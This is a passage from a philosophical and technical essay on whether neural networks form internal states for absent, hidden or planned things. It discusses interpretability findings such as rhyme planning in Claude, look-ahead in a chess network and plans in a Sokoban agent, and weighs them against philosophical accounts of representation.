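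Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tried a similar swap with birth years in Meta's open model Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They replaced the component of the name's activations along one direction with the same component from someone born in another decade. With the best direction they found, the model's predictions moved towards the other person's decade, and the average squared error fell from 13.7 to 6.4.

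In both cases, the target isn't in the prompt and the model receives no signal from it. The word "Dallas" leads the model to Texas only because of what training left in its weights, much as the word "breakfast" might make someone think of a bagel.

Activation from within is possible even in a network whose states all depend on the current input. If the network has many layers, one inner state can switch on another whose target is absent from the input. In an image classifier, for example, a picture of an empty kennel could switch on a state for kennels, which then switches on the state for dogs. It seems best to count the Texas state as activation from within, though it depends heavily on the prompt. It's a weaker case than a person's wandering thoughts, because the same prompt always produces the same activations.

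### Beliefs about a hidden process

Dallas is always in Texas, so the model can learn this once. Tracking a hidden thing that changes is harder. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on strings of letters from Mess3, an artificial process with three hidden states that produces A, B or C at each step. With the settings that Emneby and colleagues give, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time. Each state produces its own letter 85% of the time and each of the others 7.5%.

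An ideal observer would give each hidden state a probability and update all three after every letter. Suppose the states start out equally likely. If the first letter is A, the probability of the first state rises to 85%. The process may then change state, so that probability falls to about 77% before the next letter. If the next letter is B, the probabilities become about 36%, 59% and 5%. After C and then B, they would be about 5%, 59% and 36%. Both sequences end in B, so a network that gets these probabilities right must also be using the first letter.

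Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal probabilities for every possible string of the length their model could read, then fitted a linear map from the model's activations to those probabilities. The ideal probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map closely reproduced it. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which string, the pattern disappeared.

In Mess3, however, the probabilities of the hidden states and of the next letter determine each other, so the network may only be storing its next prediction. A second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and starts again. Different beliefs about its hidden state can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between predictions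 much less well (R² = 0.31), although this pattern appeared only when activations from all the layers were combined. The network was therefore storing more than its next prediction.

A good fit doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs. In Emneby and colleagues' test on the Mess3 network, an ordinary least-squares probe decoded the probabilities almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the probe's directions had almost no effect on the next letter.

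They explain why with a formula. If we take the main axes along which the activations vary, the probe gives each axis the weight

w = c/(v + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the target and the activations along that axis, v is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose an axis that the network uses has c = 0.5 and v = 1, while one that it ignores has c = 0.001 and v = 0.0001. Ordinary least squares, which sets λ to 0, gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the ignored axis gets 20 times the weight of the used one. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single axis with almost no variation accounted for over 90% of the plain probe's squared weight.

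With a suitable penalty, the probe decoded the probabilities less accurately, but changing the activations along its directions altered the next letter mostly as it should. The researchers tried about a dozen penalties and kept the one that worked best in the intervention, which makes the success slightly less impressive. A bigger problem is that they made the change just before the network's output, in a process where belief and prediction can't vary independently. The result therefore doesn't show that the network uses a belief about the hidden state as well as a prediction. The same test on the process with random bits would be more informative.

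Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens, which did not show that there were five. The transformer tracked the processes separately, in about 10 dimensions. Tracking every combination of their states would have taken 242 dimensions (3⁵ − 1). Discovering this structure from tokens alone is impressive, though here too each belief corresponds to exactly one prediction. General-purpose models can also infer hidden quantities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.2 is given about a hundred numbers drawn from the same distribution, its predictions come close to that distribution and its activations encode what it has inferred.

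The target is hidden in all these cases, but it isn't strictly absent, because every letter or number is a signal from it. The states have constancy, and in a recurrent network they also have to persist. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), recurrent networks develop the same geometry.

To make the target absent, researchers could follow the letters with a few symbols that carry no information about it, just as a screen hides the Kalman filter's object. If the probability of the first Mess3 state was 85%, it should fall to about 56% after five of these symbols. Researchers could then use a probe to check whether the network's state changes in the same way.

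In poker, the other players' cards really are hidden, but *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) provides weak evidence that a model represents anything about them. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated games and hid everyone's private cards except one player's. A probe's estimates of that player's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the calculated chances, but the chance of winning can be estimated from the player's own cards and the shared ones, which the model had seen. The researchers also didn't edit the activations.

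### Objects behind a screen

With video, researchers can hide an object in the ordinary sense. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, has an encoder that turns the visible parts of a video into activations and a predictor that fills in the activations for the hidden parts. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested the model with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. They used pairs of videos in which one was impossible, for instance because a ball rolled behind a screen and never came out, and measured how far V-JEPA's predictions were from what happened next.

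The impossible video produced the larger error in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, but in only 66% and 62% on two others. On the IntPhys pairs about whether objects continue to exist, smaller versions of V-JEPA averaged 86%, compared with 51% for untrained networks. A state representing the hidden ball would explain these results, but so might general patterns the network learned about how things move, and the error measure doesn't show what the predictor predicts is behind the screen.

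Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined this in V-JEPA 2, a later version. They hid the strip where a ball was rolling and let the predictor fill it in. They then compared the result with the encoder's activations for two complete scenes, one in which the ball kept rolling inside the strip and one in which it vanished. As a control, they ran scenes that never contained a ball.

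In one size of the model, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases just after the ball disappeared, and in none about a quarter of a second later. The share fell almost as quickly in the other two sizes. When the ball had stopped before it disappeared, the share was higher, averaging 41% from half a second on, but copying the last view would have scored about 97%. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the scene, as in the model's original training, the first model's predictions stayed closer to the scene with a moving ball for about a second.

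After a box closed over a ball, a probe on the encoder's activations identified what was inside at least 91% of the time for the next 3.5 seconds. But the encoder processes all the frames together, including the early ones in which the ball is visible, so the ball was never absent from its input. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. A new probe trained on the predictor's output detected almost perfectly whether there had been a ball. So the predictor's output kept a trace of the ball but didn't represent it as being in the box.

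The predictor's failure seems to come from its training more than its architecture. After 3,000 further training steps on simulated boxes, it predicted the ball inside the box in every scene with a hidden ball, and almost never did so when there had been no ball. This prediction persisted, but later evidence barely corrected it. The predictor often kept predicting a hidden ball even when later frames showed that the ball had gone.

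The same training raised the model's score on IntPhys from 84% to 93%. Training on scenes without boxes raised it just as much, and so did training on scenes in which nothing moved. A high score on IntPhys is therefore poor evidence that a model has a stand-in for a hidden object, which weakens the argument based on the original V-JEPA's score of 98%.

Xie and Alanwar also tested Cosmos, a model from Nvidia that predicts video from past frames only. After allowing for a control in which the ball had left the scene, they found signs of memory for a ball inside a stationary box in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two. When the box was moving, the figures were 53% and 23%. A model can keep track of a ball in a stationary box by leaving a state unchanged, but if the box moves, the state has to change with it, as an emulator's estimate would.

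## Do networks form states about what is still to come or only thought of?

If a ball was in view just before its box was closed, a network can keep track of it by retaining information it has already received. The last word of an unwritten line of poetry has not yet affected anything, so if a network has a state for that word, other internal states must have activated it, drawing on the earlier text and on whatever training left in the weights.

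### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how the model writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Since the model produces one token at a time, it could have written most of that line before any feature for a rhyming word became active.

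When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as its end. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. In one poem, they tried the same kind of change at other positions, and it had no effect. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, although their method may have missed some.

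The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" when it appears in the text. The same state can therefore detect the word when it is present and, in another poem, help produce it several tokens later. This is good evidence that the state is decouplable.

Claude is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat this experiment. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words. To replace a rhyme in "-ing" with one in "-ight", they computed

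s = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

and added s to the activations at a single token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With s added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They also checked whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in a new last word. In every model, the new word had the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict.

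Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal. But in most of their models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. A state there for the sound "-ing" may just detect how "wing" sounds, and changing it to "-ight" would make the model write as if the line had ended in "night". The sound could shape the whole second line without any state for that line's last word. Steering at the line break is better evidence of such a state, and it had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

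Other work from 2026 also suggests that models differ. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes for the rhyme were more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the next line. The largest gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. There should be no such gap if information about the rhyme simply spread to every later token. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found little planning in couplets by Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, even though the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. A good rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a model formed a state for the rhyming word before writing it.

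Evidence for planning over shorter distances is more consistent. A model that is about to answer "an eye" or "a heart" has to choose the article before the noun. When Maar and colleagues steered 23 models at the question mark towards a noun that begins with a consonant, all of them used "a" more often and "an" less often. How far ahead a network prepares seems to depend on its training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's early computation reveals about its later output. In one artificial task, the early computation revealed mostly the next few tokens, but in another that required looking further ahead, it revealed much more about later tokens.

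### Preparation or by-product?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why one would compute anything for the sake of a later token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why computation at one position can be useful at later ones. The model may use some of its computation to prepare for later tokens, which the paper calls pre-caching. Or it may compute only what helps predict the next token, and the results, called breadcrumbs, also happen to be useful at later positions.

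To separate the two, they changed how training works. Let L_i be the loss at position i in a text of n tokens. Later positions read the activations at position i, so ordinary training adjusts the computation there to reduce

L_i + L_(i+1) + … + L_n

"Myopic" training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce only L_i, the loss at that position. The model still learns to use earlier activations at later positions, but training does not adjust those activations to make them more useful later. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model had little need to prepare information for later positions.

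In the first task, a model does better if it prepares for later steps. At each step, a small transformer received a number x and a switch. It had to output x when the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it was on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives and save it. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given 1.26.

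The ordinary model saved the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance that a saved sine was never needed was 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. So transformers can learn to compute things that are useless now but might be useful later.

On ordinary English, a small model hardly prepared information for later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained networks the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in the ordinary way and with myopic training, which trains each position only to predict its own next token. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of what later positions used must therefore have been a by-product of predicting the next token at earlier positions. Myopic training harmed larger models more,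 up to 2.8 billion parameters, which fits the finding that rhyme planning increases with model size in Gemma-3. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

A loss averaged over all kinds of text doesn't show whether any particular state is a by-product. The "rabbit" features at the line break are a poor candidate for a by-product. The next words were "His hunger was" whether the line ended in "rabbit" or "habit", so choosing "rabbit" did little to help predict the next token. A more direct test would be to train a large model myopically and see whether features for rhymes still appear at the line break.

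Even a state that is a by-product might be a representation. For philosophers who base content on function, it matters that nothing shaped the state to be useful later. But training did shape the later positions to use it, and on Millikan's view a state's content depends partly on what uses it. The by-product explanation is therefore a stronger objection to saying that the model prepares for later words than to saying that a state stands in for one.

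### Chess moves that nobody has played

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 for checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the later rook move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a network that finds the knight move has a state for the rook move.

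"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers used only the network, without the search. It is a transformer that receives one position and gives a probability to each legal move. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for h4 separately from those for g6. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network could solve but a weaker version could not.

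For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time. In one of the middle layers, doing this at the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, averaged 0.55.

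A probe could also read White's second move off the activations 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues found a component that often carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. When they set to zero the one number that controls this flow, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles.

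The state at h4 is about a situation that doesn't exist yet, even if, as a sceptic can say, it tracks a property of the current board because the best moves follow from the current position. That property is perhaps that a rook on h4 would give checkmate once the pawn has moved. Another test supports this interpretation. Some parts of the network connect each square to the squares a rook could reach from it, and others do the same for knights and bishops. The researchers blocked information leaving the square of the second move, but only in the parts for the piece that would move there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5, while blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect.

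The network therefore seems to compute what a rook would do on h4 while h4 is empty, and it uses the result to choose a knight move. This is close to the most demanding grade of decoupling, which is reasoning about what is not the case. The activation also comes from within, since the network keeps no information from one position to the next.

The evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they seemed to require looking ahead. The effects were weaker when Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies a lot between positions.

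### A plan that improves while the board stays the same

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game.

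The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. The probes for a square used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square. They did much better than probes that used the board directly, and their predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

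They then made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles. The agent's input stayed the same because the board did, but the probes' predictions of what it would later do kept getting better. A state that depended only on current input couldn't have changed. In some puzzles, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer, open one.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the correct first step to the activations for a square on the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% when they used random directions of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of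 cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random directions. In the published examples, the plan for the rest of the board changed to match.

This is the best evidence so far that a network can form decoupled states without its designers building them in. The future pushes are absent, the states for them develop while the input stays constant, and changing those states changes behaviour as their supposed content predicts. The agent can still see the board throughout, much as someone planning a route can see the map.

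### Instructions and descriptions

A state for a planned word or push may be an instruction for the network's output rather than a description of anything, just as "milk" on a shopping list is an instruction to buy milk and doesn't describe the contents of anyone's basket. If so, the planned word or push is absent only in the way that a muscle contraction is absent when a motoneuron fires.

On Ward's account of directive states, an instruction can still be a representation if it brings about the same outcome through different behaviours. The "rabbit" features meet this condition. When Lindsey and colleagues activated them in different poems, one line ended with a lone white rabbit on a path, and another with someone who "loved to chat like a rabbit". But a directive representation can only go unfulfilled, not be false like a wrong belief about a hidden ball, so the rhyme experiments don't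 show that language models have descriptive states about absent things.

The chess evidence is stronger on this point. Leela's network outputs one move and then starts afresh from the next position. A state for the rook move can't be an instruction to move the rook, because the state no longer exists when the rook's turn comes. It can only affect the choice of the knight move, which makes it more like a premise than an instruction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles that the network seems to solve and then "forget", and attributes the forgetting to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. If that's right, the network can look ahead along one line and still play something else, which would be odd if the state were just an instruction.

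A state about the opponent's reply would be an even clearer case, since the network can't choose that move. But Jenner and colleagues didn't find a similarly large effect for the square of the reply. They suggest the reply may usually be too obvious to matter in their puzzles.

The Sokoban plans probably serve as both instructions and descriptions. The interventions show that the states for pushes direct what the agent does, but these states also have to fit the walls and boxes, and the agent seems to revise them when they don't.

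### Learning from imagined sequences

Some agents have a model of their surroundings by design. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns to predict how its own inner state will change, and then practises inside those predictions. In simplified form, it can update its state s in two ways:

with a new image: s(t) = f(s(t − 1), a(t − 1), x(t))

without one: s(t) = g(s(t − 1), a(t − 1))

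Here a is the agent's action and x is the image. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The agent acts in its environment and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The network learns to reconstruct each image and reward from s, and learns to make g's prediction of the next state match the state that f computes once the image has arrived.
3. Starting from a state it has really been in, the agent runs g for about 15 steps, choosing an action at each step and predicting the reward. It receives no images during these steps.
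4. Training makes the actions that led to higher predicted reward more likely.

This is very close to Grush's emulator. Using f is like running a Kalman filter with measurements, and using g is like running it with the gain at zero. Dreamer clearly uses the same states in both cases, whereas brain scans of people imagining movements leave room for doubt. The part that chooses actions reads s the same way whether or not an image helped produce it.

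But Dreamer imagines sequences only during training, when they change the weights that guide its later actions. In this respect they are more like replay in a sleeping rat than like the neural sequences that trace a rat's path home before it sets off. MuZero also has an explicit model, but uses it to choose each move.

Imagined sequences can also be wrong. In a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, an agent learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside its own model of a video game. It found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from ever firing, but this didn't work in the real game. It failed because the model's states misrepresented the monsters, and there was no current input that could have caused the error. The states weren't instructions either, because the agent doesn't control what monsters do.

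So a network can have descriptive states that work without input from the things they describe. But Dreamer's designers built in the mechanism for this, so Dreamer is weak evidence that other networks develop such states on their own.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can do something like thinking about one thing while doing another. He asked a model to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, he told it not to think about that word.

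To measure the result, he first found a direction v for the word. He took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. He then compared v with the activations h at each token of the copied sentence, using their cosine similarity:

(h · v)/(|h| |v|)

This is 1 if h and v point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

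In every model, the similarity was higher on average when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In most models, the similarity was higher than for unrelated words even when the model was told not to think about the word.

The state depends on what the request asks for as well as on the word "aquariums". The request names aquariums, just as "There is no cat in the kitchen" names a cat, so the word alone could explain the state. The comparison condition partly answers this objection, because the word appears in both requests. Lindsey also tried pairs of prompts that mention the word without asking for anything, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the two was much smaller or disappeared.

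The word is still in the context, though, and a better test would leave it out. Researchers could ask a model to think about the capital of the state containing Dallas while it copies a sentence about gardening, and then look for an internal state that represents Austin.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity fell to the level for unrelated words by the final layer, but in the older Claude 3 models it stayed higher. The older models may have been inclined to say "aquariums" without doing so. In Opus 4.1, the state doesn't look like an instruction for output. But if it has no effect on the output, it's unclear whether the model uses it for anything. In this experiment, Lindsey measured the state but didn't change it to see what effect that had.

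He did change such states in another experiment. He added the direction for a word to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the word about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Such a state can therefore affect what the model later reports. But the experimenter supplied the state, so the result isn't evidence that the model can produce one by itself.

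*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) extended the injection test to six models that also take images. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably named the injected thing. In 35% of trials with a blank grey image, it named the thing without also reporting it as visible. When the researchers made the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the thing in 3% of trials.

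Gemma often wrongly described the injected thing as visible, in 23% of these trials and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected it into the activations for the image itself, Gemma described it as seen almost half the time and almost never as a thought. In one example, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. The same kind of injection put an absent object into 87% of its captions for real photographs.

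Gemma's mistake is like trying to bite an imagined bagel. It may do better with states it forms itself when asked to imagine something, but the researchers tested this only briefly.

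## Do features that track only the present input count as representations?

Most features researchers find with probes are more ordinary than a planned rhyme. In the grammatical number example, suppose that only a plural subject in the text can switch on Pythia-70M's state for a plural subject, and that when this state is on, the model writes "are" instead of "is".

Philosophers who require a representation to stand in for something absent would say that this state doesn't represent anything, because the word "men" is still in the context when the model chooses the verb. The state also fails the weaker requirement that it be decouplable, since by assumption it can't be active without a plural subject.

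By contrast, the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues studied would count as representing the subject's number, because it has to carry the number forward after the noun is no longer in its input. So two networks could write the same verbs after the same sentences, and only one of them would represent the subject's number. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because if the noun became unavailable before the verb, the LSTM could still choose the right verb form and the imaginary Pythia couldn't.

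### Four conditions that the state meets

Yetman's conditions lead to the opposite verdict. For grammatical number, they come to this:

1. Information: the mutual information between the state and the subject's number is greater than zero.
2. Exploitability: the model can make its choice of verb depend on the state in a way that suits what the state is about.
3. Behaviour: using this information enables the model to match verbs to subjects robustly, meaning that small changes in the circumstances don't upset it.
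4. Role: the state is a working part of the mechanism that produces the verb.

The experiments on Pythia-70M and BERT support all four. In Yetman's example of a state that fails the fourth, removing information about parts of speech only makes it harder for a model to tell dogs from horses.

The condition on behaviour matters most. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Someone who described only the squirrel's nerves and muscles would need a new explanation each time, but a goal and a sense of where the feeder is explain every case. In the same way, a single state that tracks plural subjects explains why a model writes "are" after "The men", after "The men in the park" and after thousands of sentence openings that nobody has written before.

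It isn't obvious how robust the behaviour has to be. Yetman describes a driver who always turns right, which gets her to the school from anywhere in town until roadworks block one of the turns. Similarly, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would do well on "The men are" and fail on "The man with the children is". Yetman thinks there is no universal threshold of robustness, so whether a state meets his condition depends partly on which sentences the researcher wants to explain.

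Yetman's main argument that language models have representations is that they aren't look-up tables, which are stored lists of inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give you 13 × 12, but Othello-GPT kept choosing legal moves in games of a kind that its training data had left out. This is a good argument against look-up tables, but detectors can also handle new inputs. A thermostat, for example, can respond correctly to a higher temperature than it has ever registered before. So success on new inputs doesn't count against a sceptic who thinks the number state is only a detector. Yetman could accept this, since he lists feature detectors among his standard examples of representations.

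### Two maps of Toronto

Harding, unlike Yetman, requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, partly because correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. Yetman answers with two maps of Toronto. The first is accurate, but its owner takes the top to be south instead of north and gets lost every time. The second shows only the highways correctly, but a driver who stays on them does as well as with a perfect map. Yetman argues that accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure, and concludes that his list doesn't need to include misrepresentation.

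These examples support less than he thinks. Harding requires only that a state could be wrong, and both maps could be wrong. The map with the good highways is wrong about most of the city, and we have to say so to describe the example.

The omission matters when we ask what a state is about. Suppose a test set has 500 sentences with plural subjects and 500 with singular ones, and the state is active for all the plural sentences and for 50 singular ones that contain a distracting plural noun. Its mutual information with "the subject is plural" is about 0.76 bits. Its mutual information with "the subject is plural, or is one of the singular subjects that the model misclassifies" is about 0.99 bits, which is the state's full entropy. The model also writes "are" in all 550 of these sentences. If Yetman's conditions allow the content "plural", they seem to allow the longer content too, and then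 the state never misrepresents. We would normally object that "are" is a mistake in 50 of the sentences, but Yetman deliberately avoids tying representation to success.

He admits that he hasn't explained what determines the content of a language model's states, so this is more of a gap than an error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* begins with the complaint that most interpretability research has the same gap.

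A map is also an odd model for a detector, because you can use a map away from the place it shows. A closer comparison is a phone that only displays the name of the street you are on. It meets all four conditions, since you could use it to turn at the right corner, but you couldn't plan a route with it. Most people would still say that it represents the street, and that it is wrong if it displays "Queen Street" when you are on King Street. That supports Yetman's view. But the phone, unlike the number state, has a reader to whom its words already mean something.

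### Where the content comes from

Philosophers say that a street name has derived content, because its meaning comes only from how people use it. Intrinsic content doesn't depend on interpreters. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, "The Vector Grounding Problem", by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that the states of language models have intrinsic content, and that a model doesn't need senses or a body for this.

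They appeal to function, much as Dretske and Millikan did. On their view, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the job of doing so. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out a difficulty for any such theory: language models didn't evolve. Training is the obvious substitute for evolution. Whenever a model gave too low a probability to "are" after a plural subject, training adjusted the weights, including those that produce the number state. This history gives us a reason to call the 50 wrong verbs mistakes, and so supplies the standard that Yetman's conditions lack.

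For grammatical number, we don't have to decide whether a language model's states can be about the outside world. English speakers say "the scissors are sharp" of a single pair and "the furniture is new" of ten chairs. The verb agrees with the noun's grammatical number, however many objects there are, so the state's target is in the text. Its content is therefore easier to establish than that of a state for a bridge, and the target is usually present when the model uses the state.

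### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues don't try to decide between such accounts. They sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels, depending on whether a state carries information, whether the system could use it, and whether the system does use it. Lasri and colleagues' experiments on BERT show how these can come apart:

| Where the activations are | They carry the subject's number | A linear probe can read it | BERT uses it to choose the verb |
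|---|---|---|---|
| At the blank, input layer | No | No | No |
| At the noun, earliest layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At the noun, layer 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| At the blank, layer 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At layer 10, grammatical number can still be read at the noun, but erasing it there doesn't change the verb. People who agree about every fact in the table can still disagree about whether BERT represents number there. It does if "representation" means information the model could use, but not if it means information the model does use.

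Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research. An engineer who wants to control a robotic arm from brain activity needs a signal that a simple decoder can read, and it doesn't matter much whether the brain uses that signal. But when a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many of its neurons carry information about direction, and a researcher who wants to explain the judgement has to find the ones that affect it. The strict notion can also miss information that is stored but not yet used. For example, someone who has memorized a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored something that won't guide their behaviour until they learn the language.

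None of the three levels requires the target to be absent. Baker and colleagues mention that imagination fits badly with the idea of representation as information, because it's unclear what sensory input an imagined scene would depend on. They also count a rodent's imagined routes as usable for some later task. But a system can use a state that works only when its target is present, such as the number state, so whether a state can be decoupled from its target is a separate question from whether it meets any of the three levels.

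Visitors to a poster at a 2024 conference marked the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some marked a less demanding level for publishing than for thinking, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, but it suggests that authors who write "represents" sometimes have more in mind than their experiments have tested.

### Is representation in AI a different kind of thing?

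Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that representations in AI should not be equated with those in cognitive science or with scientific models. According to Sprevak and Fallon, they think the AI concept of representation differs fundamentally in its treatment of semantic content, misrepresentation and use. If they are right, philosophers who ask whether the number state meets a standard designed for minds may be asking the wrong question.

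This fits the loose usage in machine learning, which doesn't allow for misrepresentation, but it fits the experiments on grammatical number less well. When Giulianelli and colleagues corrected the LSTM's state, they assumed that it represented grammatical number, that it had done so incorrectly, and that it affected the verb. At least some AI researchers therefore work with a concept of representation close to the one in cognitive science.

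A difference between concepts also wouldn't show that the states they apply to differ, just as botanists and cooks can use "fruit" differently while talking about the same tomato.

### A vague word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023), 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers answered questions about cases much like grammatical number. In a typical case, people look at pictures of faces and houses, and researchers find a brain area that responds to the faces. On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the area responds to faces, processes them and carries information about them, but neither agreed nor disagreed that it represents them. Their answers to that last question clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement. Yet a large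 majority of participants thought that cognition involves representations.

Some participants learned that the brain area was part of a wider network for recognizing faces. This had no detectable effect on whether they thought the area represents faces, although philosophers usually treat how the rest of the system uses a state as central to whether it represents something. When the area responded once to a house, the scientists tended to deny that it had misrepresented anything. The survey didn't include a case where the area stays active after the face has gone, so we can't tell whether that would have made participants more willing to say that it represents faces.

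Favela and Machery worry that this uncertainty does harm, because researchers can argue at length about whether some brain activity represents a thing without agreeing on what would settle the question. They don't say whether scientists should sharpen the word "representation" or drop it. In a precis of the paper, they mention a third option, accepting the vagueness. Biologists have done this with "gene", and the looseness of that word makes it easier to use across fields.

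Sprevak and Fallon say that Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa treat the vagueness of "representation" as "a feature, not a bug". In their own summary, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa are more cautious. They think the vagueness is unavoidable at this stage of research, when a definition would only create an appearance of precision. A reader of their post asked how scientists will recognize a successful explanation of cognition if they can't yet say what one looks like. That is a fair question, but scientists have often recognized good explanations that they couldn't have described in advance.

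This defence of vagueness is weaker for grammatical number in a language model. Researchers can already report which layers carry the number, where the model uses it, and what happens when the noun is unavailable. The word "represents" adds little to a paper that reports all of this, and it may mislead readers if the paper reports only a probe's accuracy.

### Switching a feature on by hand

Steering seems to offer an easy way to show that a feature can be decoupled from its target, which is what many defenders of the requirement ask for. An experimenter can switch the feature on when its usual cause is missing, and the model then acts as if the target were there.

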